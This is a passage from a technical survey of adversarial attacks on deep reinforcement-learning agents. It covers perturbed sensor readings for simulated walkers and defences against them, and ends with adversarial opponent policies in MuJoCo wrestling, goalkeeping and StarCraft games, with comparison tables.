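where $p$ gives the transition probabilities. The false reading appears only inside $\pi$, because it can influence the world only through the victim's action. The term $\tilde V(s')$ makes this a multi-step attack, since it values the next state on the assumption that the attacker will continue to interfere there as harmfully as possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that starting from any guess for $\tilde V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true worst case.

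They also found that a good policy for an ordinary MDP can be a bad one in an SA-MDP. In a three-state example, the attacker always shows the victim a wrong state, so a victim that has learned the right action for every state earns no reward. A victim that acts at random still earns some, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. In some SA-MDPs, no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, so the designer has to accept a lower return from one starting state to get a higher return from another.

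### Three ways to choose a false reading

An attacker can solve the equation above exactly for a small grid, but must approximate the solution for a walker, because its readings vary continuously. Three methods of approximation have become standard.

Robust SARSA, from the 2020 paper, learns how good each action is for the victim and then looks for a reading that triggers a bad one. The attacker first runs the victim undisturbed and records each state, action and reward together with the next state and action. It then trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ by minimising

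$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each prediction match the reward received plus the prediction for the next step. The second penalises the network when a tiny change in the action changes its prediction a lot. During the attack, the attacker starts from the true reading and adjusts it in small steps, within the limit, to lower $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$. The penalty matters because a jagged or inaccurate $Q$ would send these steps in the wrong direction.

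Many agents have a value network left over from training, but it can be of little use to an attacker. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, learn only the value of states. An attacker can use such a network to find a sensor reading that looks like a bad state, but that reading may not cause a bad action in the current state. On Walker2d, an attack using the victim's own value network reduced its return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while Robust SARSA reduced it to 914.

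Robust SARSA accounts for future rewards, but it learns its $Q$ from undisturbed episodes. It therefore chooses each perturbation as if no others would follow. Like the rules based on the victim's own estimates, it can miss a perturbation that is useful only because it sets up a later one.

SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an adversarial policy. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$ for every sensor reading. The software clips $s+\Delta$ to the permitted range and passes the result to the victim, which acts on it. PPO then adjusts the attacker's network to reduce the victim's reward.

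Sun and colleagues split the work in two in a method called PA-AD. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action $\hat a$ would be bad for the victim to take now, considering everything that follows. An "actor", which does no learning, then searches for the permitted reading that brings the victim's action closest to it:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\rVert$$

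The search uses the gradients of the victim's network, so PA-AD requires white-box access, which SA-RL doesn't need. Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director produces an optimal attack. Choosing actions instead of readings doesn't weaken the attack, since a false reading does harm only through the action it causes. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best reading, but in practice the actor takes a few gradient steps and may not find it.

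### How the number of outputs affects training

At every step, SA-RL's adversary outputs 17 numbers on HalfCheetah and 111 on Ant, while PA-AD's director outputs only 6 and 8. If each number could take only its highest or lowest value, SA-RL would have $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, combinations per step on HalfCheetah, compared with 64 for PA-AD. On Ant, it would have about $2.6\times10^{33}$, compared with 256.

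A neural network doesn't need to try them all, because it generalises from those it has tried. But its only feedback is one number, the victim's reward, and training has to infer from it which of the network's outputs helped. The more outputs vary at once, the harder it is to detect each one's contribution, and the more episodes training needs.

The difference is far larger when the observations are images. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for the same number of steps on Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN player still scored 20 under SA-RL, about the same as under random noise. It scored −10 under a one-step gradient attack and −21 under PA-AD. An optimal SA-RL attacker would have been at least as strong as either, but training did not come close to producing one.

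PA-AD can take longer to run than SA-RL despite its smaller set of actions, because it has to search for a reading at every step. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) timed the two methods when using them to train defended HalfCheetah agents. Collecting and processing the episodes took almost four times as long with PA-AD as with SA-RL, and total training took 1.8 times as long. PA-AD can therefore be worth the extra time on Ant, where it removes 103 outputs, but less worthwhile on Hopper, where it removes eight.

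### From standing still to running backwards

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with earlier attacks on undefended agents, and Sun and colleagues later ran PA-AD on the same agents. The table shows the average return over 50 episodes. "Largest action change" is a one-step attack that picks whichever reading changes the victim's action most.

| Body | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
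|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust SARSA made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, cutting their return to less than a tenth of normal. SA-RL made them run backwards. A few bad actions may be enough to stop a body, but running backwards takes a coordinated series of strides, so each false reading has to produce a movement that sets up the next stride. Robust SARSA chooses each perturbation on the assumption that the victim will then go back to running forwards, so its objective doesn't reward building up such a series.

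The gap between Robust SARSA and SA-RL is much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. Episodes in both end when the body falls, so an attacker that trips it early has done most of the possible damage and gains little from planning further.

The comparison also favoured SA-RL because Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the strongest, but tried only 30 settings for Robust SARSA. Even so, Robust SARSA did more damage in 5 of the 28 combinations of body and agent they tested. Four of those five agents had trained against attackers of the SA-RL type but not against Robust SARSA.

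### Defended agents and stronger attackers

There are two main ways to defend a walker. The first is to make the victim's action change little when its readings change little. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the return lost to the best attack is at most

$$\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

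where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference that the false reading makes to the probability of any set of actions. They therefore added a penalty for such differences to the agent's training, a method now often called SA-Reg. The bound explains why the penalty should help, but it rarely guarantees anything for a real agent. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, while an attack can never cost more than 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only if no permitted error changes those probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

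The second way is to train the agent against an attacker. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), an SA-RL attacker trains for one round against a frozen agent, then the agent trains for one round against the frozen attacker, and so on. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining ATLA with a memory and the smoothness penalty. Their Ant agent scored 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

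The next attack, PA-AD, cut the same agent's return further, to 220. An Ant agent trained with only the smoothness penalty had a return of 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then trained agents against PA-AD, a method they called PA-ATLA, and the resulting Ant agent had a return of 2,986 under PA-AD.

### Testing against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues studied how many attackers a test needs. All three standard attackers involve training, and the result depends on hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the tester chooses beforehand. Most earlier evaluations used between 30 and 200 attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328: 1,296 for PA-AD, 600 for SA-RL and 432 for Robust SARSA. Their lists of settings give 776 distinct combinations, which would make 2,328 attackers with three random seeds each.

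Every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, the same number as the victims. Andam and colleagues then ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. Testing six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per body, or almost a year on one processor core, not counting choosing the defences' settings. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same numbers of each attacker.

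Thirty attackers may be too few. If 1% of settings produce a really damaging attacker, 30 settings chosen at random have a 26% chance of including at least one, and 200 have an 87% chance.

Andam and colleagues ran 432 PA-AD settings against each of six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% from each. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Part of the difference could be chance, since many settings may be almost equally strong and luck would then decide which reach the top 5%. Either way, a tester can't safely save work by reusing a short list of settings that worked on another agent.

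Random search is a common way to save computation. Andam and colleagues tried it with Robust SARSA against agents trained by PA-ATLA, drawing 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings at random from the same ranges as the full grid. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the grid did, although the larger ones came close. So 56 random settings might be enough for a rough estimate of robustness, at least for this attacker and defence. The test didn't include SA-RL or PA-AD, which have more settings to tune.

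### Six defences compared

The evaluation covered SA-Reg, ATLA with SA-RL (SA-ATLA), PA-ATLA and three other defences. Radial trains the agent on a bound on how badly a permitted error could affect each step. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the victim's return under the worst attack.

The sixth is Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, which estimates that return without an extra network or extra episodes. It first computes how far permitted errors could push the agent's action in each recorded state. From this it constructs a worst-case policy $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$, which makes good actions as unlikely as the errors allow and bad ones as likely. It then reweights the episodes the agent has already recorded, multiplying the return of each by

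$$\rho=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

If the worst-case policy is half as likely as the agent to take each of three good actions, an episode containing them counts for one-eighth as much. The agent trains to keep the reweighted return high or close to the normal return. Because each weight is a product of probability ratios, it can shrink toward zero or become very large over a long episode, so Advis computes the weights over short stretches and gradually increases the permitted error during training. Its estimate also values actions by their consequences for an undisturbed agent, so it can miss the same combinations that Robust SARSA misses.

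The table gives the return that the most damaging attacker of each type left.

| Body | Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
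| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper | Radial | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| Hopper | SA-ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | 1,569 | 1,642 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d | Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
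| Walker2d | SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

The WocaR-RL agent for HalfCheetah had the highest undisturbed return of the six, 5,666, but the lowest under attack, −89. On Walker2d, the attack cut the WocaR-RL agent's return from 6,403 to 185. Advis kept the most return under attack on all three bodies, but its Hopper agent had the lowest undisturbed return of the six.

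Not all of the collapse is due to better attackers. Andam and colleagues tested each defence alone, with a small network and 2 million training steps. The best ATLA agents of 2021 also had a memory and a smoothness penalty, and the ATLA agents for HalfCheetah trained for 5 million steps. Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code for all the methods, partly because the original SA-Reg program contained an error that later programs had inherited. The table fairly compares the six methods under equal conditions, but it doesn't prove the published versions would have done as badly.

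### Ranking agents by their worst results

With thousands of attackers per agent, testers also have to decide how to summarise the results. Suppose agent A earns a return of 5,000 against 98 of 100 attackers and 0 against the other two, while agent B earns 4,000 against all of them. A has the higher mean return, at 4,900, but a real attacker would use one of the two attacks that work, and A would then earn nothing.

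The minimum ranks B first. A less severe measure, the conditional value at risk ($\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$), is the average return over the most damaging fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. Over the worst 5%, A averages 3,000 and B 4,000, but over the worst 20%, A averages 4,500 and is ahead again. Andam and colleagues found that the choice of measure also changed the ranking of five real agents facing 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent ranked first by both mean and median had catastrophic failures, while the only agent without any ranked lower. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers and lost to it over larger fractions.

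They recommend a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable. But one weakness of CVaR is that it depends on which settings the tester includes. Adding a thousand useless attackers improves every agent's CVaR and mean but leaves the minimum unchanged.

The minimum in the table also understates the worst case, because Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean for each attacker, which averages the middle half of the episodes and drops the best and worst quarters. An attacker that made the victim fall in one episode out of five could look harmless by this measure.

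### Whether learned planning makes the strongest attacker

Robust SARSA did the most damage in 10 of the table's 18 rows, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. Robust SARSA also had the fewest attackers and the shortest training. In theory, no attack within the error limit can do more damage than an optimal SA-RL or PA-AD attacker, but Robust SARSA has no such guarantee.

Many of the margins are tiny, but the one for the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d is large. The agent scored 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 under the strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers, and 1,624 under Robust SARSA. An SA-RL attacker could in principle have sent the same false readings as Robust SARSA, so an optimal one would have reduced the score to about 1,624 or lower. All 600 fell short of that by at least 3,000 points.

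The likely cause is how each attacker starts. SA-RL begins with roughly random perturbations, and a defended agent hardly reacts to these. In the 2021 tests, random noise did no harm to a Walker2d agent trained with the smoothness penalty. An SA-RL attacker may therefore learn only to slow the victim slightly and never find the series of errors that makes it fall. Robust SARSA learns from ordinary episodes which actions are bad and uses the victim's gradients to find perturbations that cause them, so it doesn't have to find a successful attack by chance. PA-AD also uses those gradients, but its director still has to learn by trial and error which actions to push the victim toward.

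The learned policies did better on HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode. Robust SARSA came first there only twice, by about one point and five points, compared with eight of the 12 rows for Hopper and Walker2d. This fits the 2021 results, where planning helped most on bodies that could be made to run backwards.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of training failure in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. They trained SA-RL attackers with PPO and with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience as well as new episodes. Against one Walker2d agent with a smoothness penalty, the agent's return was 4,101 under the PPO attacker and 293 under the SAC attacker. The victim, the error limit and the attacker's goal were the same, so the difference came from training. However, PPO produced the stronger attacker against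 a Hopper agent with the same defence, whose return was 1,528 under PPO and 3,686 under SAC.

Nakanishi and colleagues also found agents for which a simple gradient attack did more damage than any learned policy. One HalfCheetah agent kept a return of at least 5,216 against four kinds of learned attacker, but only 4,647 when the attacker used gradients to lower the victim's own estimate of its return. Their defence trains that estimate on the assumption that attacks will continue. Unlike the usual estimate, it therefore accounts for future attacks, so an attacker with access to it can skip much of the planning.

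Another way around the difficulty is to separate planning from deception. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) first trained an agent to do the task as badly as possible, with no victim involved. They then perturbed the victim's sensor readings to make it imitate that agent. This attack can miss the optimum because the bad agent may do things that no permitted perturbation would make the victim do. It still beat SA-RL on three of four bodies, all but HalfCheetah. On Hopper, it cut the victim's score to 112, compared with 637 under SA-RL.

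Qiaoben and colleagues also used a small grid to explain why simply disrupting the victim can fail. The route to the goal and the route to the worst outcome share a cell, and both require the same move there. An attacker that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action prevents that move, which keeps the victim from reaching the worst outcome. The best attacker leaves the victim alone in that cell and misleads it elsewhere.

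Andam and colleagues trained all of their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with PPO, varying the learning rates and other settings in their grid but not the algorithm. For one of Nakanishi and colleagues' agents, the choice of algorithm made a difference of 3,800 points. Even the lowest returns in Andam and colleagues' table may therefore be well above the true worst case.

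## Opponents trained to defeat simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers

An attacker who controls a second robot in the same arena can change what the victim observes without access to its sensors, because the victim already observes that robot and the attacker chooses how it moves. Gleave and colleagues tested whether movement alone could make well-trained agents fail, using two-player games in MuJoCo, the simulator in which the walkers ran. Some of the attackers won most of their games while lying on the floor. Later researchers mostly kept these games and either changed the attacker's reward or gave the attacker more information about the victim.

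### Four games and eleven victims

Trapit Bansal and colleagues published the games in 2018, along with trained players for each. A player observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints.

| Game | Bodies | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | two humanoids | the kicker scores, or the goalkeeper stays near the goal and keeps the ball out | 3 kickers |
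| You Shall Not Pass | two humanoids | the runner crosses a line, or the blocker prevents it | 1 runner |
| Sumo Humans | two humanoids | the opponent falls first | 3 wrestlers |
| Sumo Ants | two four-legged robots | the opponent falls first | 4 wrestlers |

In the original Sumo games, if a player falls before its opponent has touched it, the match is a draw. Gleave and colleagues changed this rule so that an attacker could win without contact.

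The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, each against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. This variety should make a player robust, because the player cannot rely on the habits of one opponent. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as any victim, and saw only the victim's behaviour. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

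The attacker received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, and no feedback on individual movements. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim from different random starting points and reported the best, measured over 1,000 games.

### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker plays the blocker. It drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of games this way, while a normal blocker won 47% against the same runner. The attacker also doesn't stand up when it plays the goalkeeper in Kick and Defend.

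A Sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attackers in Sumo Ants did poorly.

### Why the victims fell

The attacker could have been winning simply by getting in the runner's path. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each runner lost.

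| Runner | Lost to normal blocker | Lost to trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of games against the attacker. A runner that can't see an obstacle has more trouble avoiding it, so the attacker must have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by blocking its path. The other games showed a similar trend.

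The result also means that nobody can rank these runners on a single scale, since each is better than the other against one of the two blockers. Self-play tends to rely on such a scale, because a player that keeps beating its earlier versions should be getting better against everyone. Extra information also lowered the expected result of the runner that had it, which never happens to an ideal reasoner.

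A second possibility is that anything unfamiliar confuses the victims. Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so most victims could cope with unfamiliar opponents that weren't trained to defeat them. A humanoid that exerts no force also collapses, which suggests that lying on the floor isn't enough to defeat a victim and that the particular posture or movement matters. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker because the kickers often failed even against the two untrained opponents, which won 30% to 50% of games.

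Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the victim's network, 128 numbers per step, over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which patterns were common. The attacker produced the least probable patterns of any opponent. But the random opponent produced patterns that were only slightly more probable, and it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activity alone does not explain why the attack works.

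They suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what it observes, as other researchers had found for image classifiers. A humanoid opponent's position takes up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, while a four-legged opponent's takes up only 15. The weak results in Sumo Ants fit this idea, but the comparison covers only two bodies, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple. The rules of a game can also limit the attacker's options, as the rule about falling does in Sumo. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) studies a race between two four-legged robots in which a player loses at once if it violates a safety constraint, so an attacker there could use only postures and movements that satisfy it.

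Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, later ran the reverse test, hiding the victim from the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, because a blocker has to see the runner to stop it. The win rate of an attacker trained by Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%, so most of its success came from a routine it could carry out without watching how the runner reacted. In Sumo Humans, the same method's attacker won 22% of games when it could see the victim. When it couldn't, it won none but drew most. In Kick and Defend, all ten reported rates were identical with and without sight, so the blinding probably had no effect.

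### Rewarding the attacker for changing the victim's next move

With one reward per game, the attacker has to discover the victim's weakness through wins alone. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the training objective that applies at every step:

$$\lambda_t\Big(\lVert\hat a_v-a_v\rVert-\lVert\hat o_v-o_v\rVert\Big)$$

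Here $o_v$ and $a_v$ are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, and $\hat o_v$ and $\hat a_v$ are the observation and action that would have followed if the attacker had moved differently. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action.

Computing it requires one network trained to predict the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions, and another trained to imitate the victim's policy. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the victim's observations and actions.

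The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how strongly the attacker influences the victim's action. Wu and colleagues estimate this from the imitating network by calculating how strongly each input affects the predicted action. They then keep only the inputs that describe the attacker, scaled by their importance, and check how much the predicted action changes. If it barely changes, the attacker's position largely determines what the victim does, and the weight is close to 1.

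In You Shall Not Pass, the new attackers won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for attackers trained with PPO alone. They reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, they won 100% of games, compared with 90% for PPO alone. The extra term brought no improvement when its weight was constant, and random weights lowered the win rate to about 40%. The term covers only the next step, so the attacker still relies on the reward at the end of the game to learn which changes in the victim's behaviour lead to a fall.

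The 50% for PPO alone seems to conflict with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported in the same game. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting points of training. They averaged over eight starting points, while the 86% comes from the best of five attackers.

### When a draw is worth having

Gleave and colleagues' attacker maximises its own reward. In a zero-sum game this also minimises the victim's reward, but many games are not quite zero-sum. Some penalise both players for a draw, for example by scoring a win as 1 and a loss or a draw as −1.

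| Result for the attacker | Attacker's reward | Victim's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Draw | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | 1 | −2 |

An attacker trained only on its own reward has no incentive to draw rather than lose, even though a draw denies the victim a win. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained the attacker to maximise its own reward minus the victim's, summed over the game. Their method trains one network to estimate the attacker's future reward and another to estimate the victim's, then adjusts the attacker's policy in small updates designed to keep the difference from shrinking. Unlike Gleave and colleagues' attack, this method requires the victim's reward at each step of the game.

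In Sumo Ants, the new attacker learned to jump to the ground before the victim could touch it. Guo and colleagues used the original rule, which counts this as a draw, and the attacker avoided defeat in about 88% of games. The attacker was exploiting the rules of the game and would have denied any victim a win, so blinding the victim made almost no difference.

The largest gain came in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and earn rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources. An attacker can accumulate these rewards without hurting its opponent. Attackers trained on the difference between their own reward and their opponent's won 98% of games, compared with 31% for attackers trained on their own reward alone.

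It is less clear whether the StarCraft attackers won by confusing the victim. When Guo and colleagues blinded the victim to the attacker, the victim's rate of wins and draws rose from 64% to 98% against the older type of attacker, but only from 2% to 24% against the new type. The new attacker may simply have been the stronger player, or it may have found a weakness that doesn't depend on what the victim sees. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, blinding raised the victim's rate against the new attacker from 26% to 98%.

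Guo and colleagues point out that their change makes no difference in a strictly zero-sum game, where both objectives are equivalent. *Keep on Going* (2025) has since used their modified objective to train humanoid robots, because an attacker in a zero-sum setting may stop improving, which leaves the robot with an opponent too weak to learn from.

In games where both players share one reward, the attacker can ruin the result by failing to do its own part, which reveals nothing about the victim. In one test in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), ordinary adversarial policies reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. The paper's own method allows only attackers whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. One of these attackers cut the joint reward to 4.6, compared with 240 when the victim played with a copy of itself. It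 exploited a real weakness, the victim's reliance on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

### Predicting the victim or reading its network

Bui and colleagues kept Guo and colleagues' objective and gave the attacker a prediction of the victim's next action. The prediction comes from an imitator, a network trained alongside the attacker to behave like the victim. Another network is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and the imitator is trained to make them harder to distinguish. Training the imitator alongside the attacker matters because the attacker's changing behaviour keeps putting the victim in new situations, where an imitator trained on old games might predict the wrong action.

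In principle, the forecast adds nothing for an attacker that sees the full state, because the victim's policy is fixed and the state already determines the odds of each of its actions. The forecast can still save the attacker from learning those odds through trial and error. In Sumo Humans, the attacker's win rate was 73%, up from 36% with Guo and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues' attacker knelt to stay in the ring, while the new one balanced on both knees and dodged the victim.

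A second version also trains the imitator to reduce the attacker's reward, so the forecasts come from a somewhat stronger player than the real victim. This raised the win rate from 58% to 67% in You Shall Not Pass and from 85% to 89% in Kick and Defend, but made no real difference in either Sumo game.

An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's network directly, so it doesn't need an imitator. Casper and colleagues let their football attackers read up to three things from the network at each step, and the attackers learned about ten times faster with this access. The first is the victim's action probabilities, which show what it is about to do. The second is the victim's estimate of its own future reward. This is roughly the negative of the attacker's, so it helps the attacker quickly learn which situations are to its advantage. The third is the activity of the network's last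 layer, which shows how the victim represents the game. Attackers that could read this layer did best, while those with only the action probabilities and the reward estimate improved less.

These football victims had trained for only 50 million steps, the same number as the attackers, so an attacker that wins may just be better at football. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how quickly attackers learn than about flaws in the victims.

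When Wu and colleagues gave their attack white-box access, replacing their imitation of the victim's policy with the real network, the attacker's win rate stayed about the same. They used the network only to calculate the extra term in the objective, and the imitation was evidently accurate enough for that.

### Attacking as a bystander

All these attackers were players in the victim's game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead trains bystanders, such as a third group of StarCraft II soldiers that belongs to neither army. The bystanders can affect the victims only by moving around in the shared space.

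A bystander doesn't win or lose the game, and the method assumes that it never learns the victims' rewards. Its designers therefore wrote a reward based on two ways for the victims to fail, by suffering damage or by taking too long. A bystander also sees only part of the battlefield and can't calculate this reward at each step. An LSTM, a network with a memory, estimates it from what the bystander has seen so far. The only check on these estimates comes at the end of the episode, when training compares their sum with a reward $R$ based on the outcome and reduces the error

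$$\Big(R-\sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

where $M(o_t)$ is the network's estimate at step $t$. In this way a single result at the end becomes a signal for every step.

In a battle of eight marines against eight, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. It fell from 100% to 10% for a single large unit facing 30 small ones, and from 100% to 12% for cars on a simulated motorway. With two bystanders in the eight-marine battle, training took 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million using the kind of reward used in earlier attacks. But on the hardest map, the two rewards were equally effective.

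These figures compare an attack with no attack. They don't show how much harm a bystander would do by moving at random or standing in the way, which Gleave and colleagues measured using untrained opponents. Some of the harm may come from obstruction that needs no training.

### Choosing the reward and the moment

Designing a reward for each game takes work. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to do it. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four candidate rewards as code. Each candidate is used to train an attacker briefly. GPT-4o then compares the training records and writes four more candidates based on the best one. Four rounds were enough, with 32 calls to GPT-4o in total.

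The reward for Sumo Humans gives points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent. It emphasises stability at first and shifts toward aggression as the attacker wins more often. Much of this rewards good wrestling in general, so a high win rate is weaker evidence of a specific flaw in the victim than the same rate for an attacker that lies on the floor, unless the victim does much better when blinded to the attacker.

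Jiang and colleagues then looked for critical states, the moments when a mistake harms the victim most. They trained a separate network to choose a limited number of steps where replacing the victim's action with a random one would reduce the victim's reward the most. The table shows how often the victim failed.

| Game | No interference | Random actions at random moments | Random actions at chosen moments |
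|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 88% |

As in the Atari games, timing matters far more than the number of disturbances. In the last stage of training, the attacker receives a bonus much like Wu and colleagues' extra term, but only at the critical states. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because the trained attacker never overrides the victim's actions. But finding the critical states requires overriding them, so an attacker would need a copy of the victim to experiment on.

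### Comparing the attackers

Three of these papers tested Gleave and colleagues' method and Guo and colleagues' method in the same games. The table gives each attacker's win rate. Guo and colleagues' figures are 100% minus the victim's win and draw rates. The last column shows the second version of Bui and colleagues' attacker and Jiang and colleagues' full method.

| Game | Tested by | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Tester's new method |
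|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Guo and colleagues | 55% | 86% | – |
| Kick and Defend | Bui and colleagues | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| Kick and Defend | Jiang and colleagues | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% | – |
| You Shall Not Pass | Bui and colleagues | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Sumo Humans | Guo and colleagues | 35% | 47% | – |
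| Sumo Humans | Bui and colleagues | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Humans | Jiang and colleagues | 37% | 51% | 65% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. In Kick and Defend, Gleave and colleagues' method won between 48% and 68% of games depending on who ran it, a wider spread than most of the gains in the last column. The figures of 91% and 89% therefore don't show that Jiang and colleagues' attacker is stronger than Bui and colleagues' in that game.

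Guo and colleagues' objective has the best-supported gain. Training with it beat training on the attacker's own reward in all nine rows, by 12 to 32 percentage points, and two of the three groups had no stake in that result. Bui and colleagues' imitator made a large difference only in Sumo Humans. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the language model's rewards added six to nine points to Guo and colleagues' method, and training on critical states added another four or five. Training on critical states also helped the older methods. In each game, it brought Guo and colleagues' attacker within one point of an attacker that used the language model's rewards without critical states.

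### Retraining the victims

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner given this training against the attacker alone could no longer play well against normal blockers. One trained against both did better, but a normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training.

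Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without touching it. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining had removed the original confusion and that more rounds might help. Later work tested repeated rounds at much larger scale in Go.

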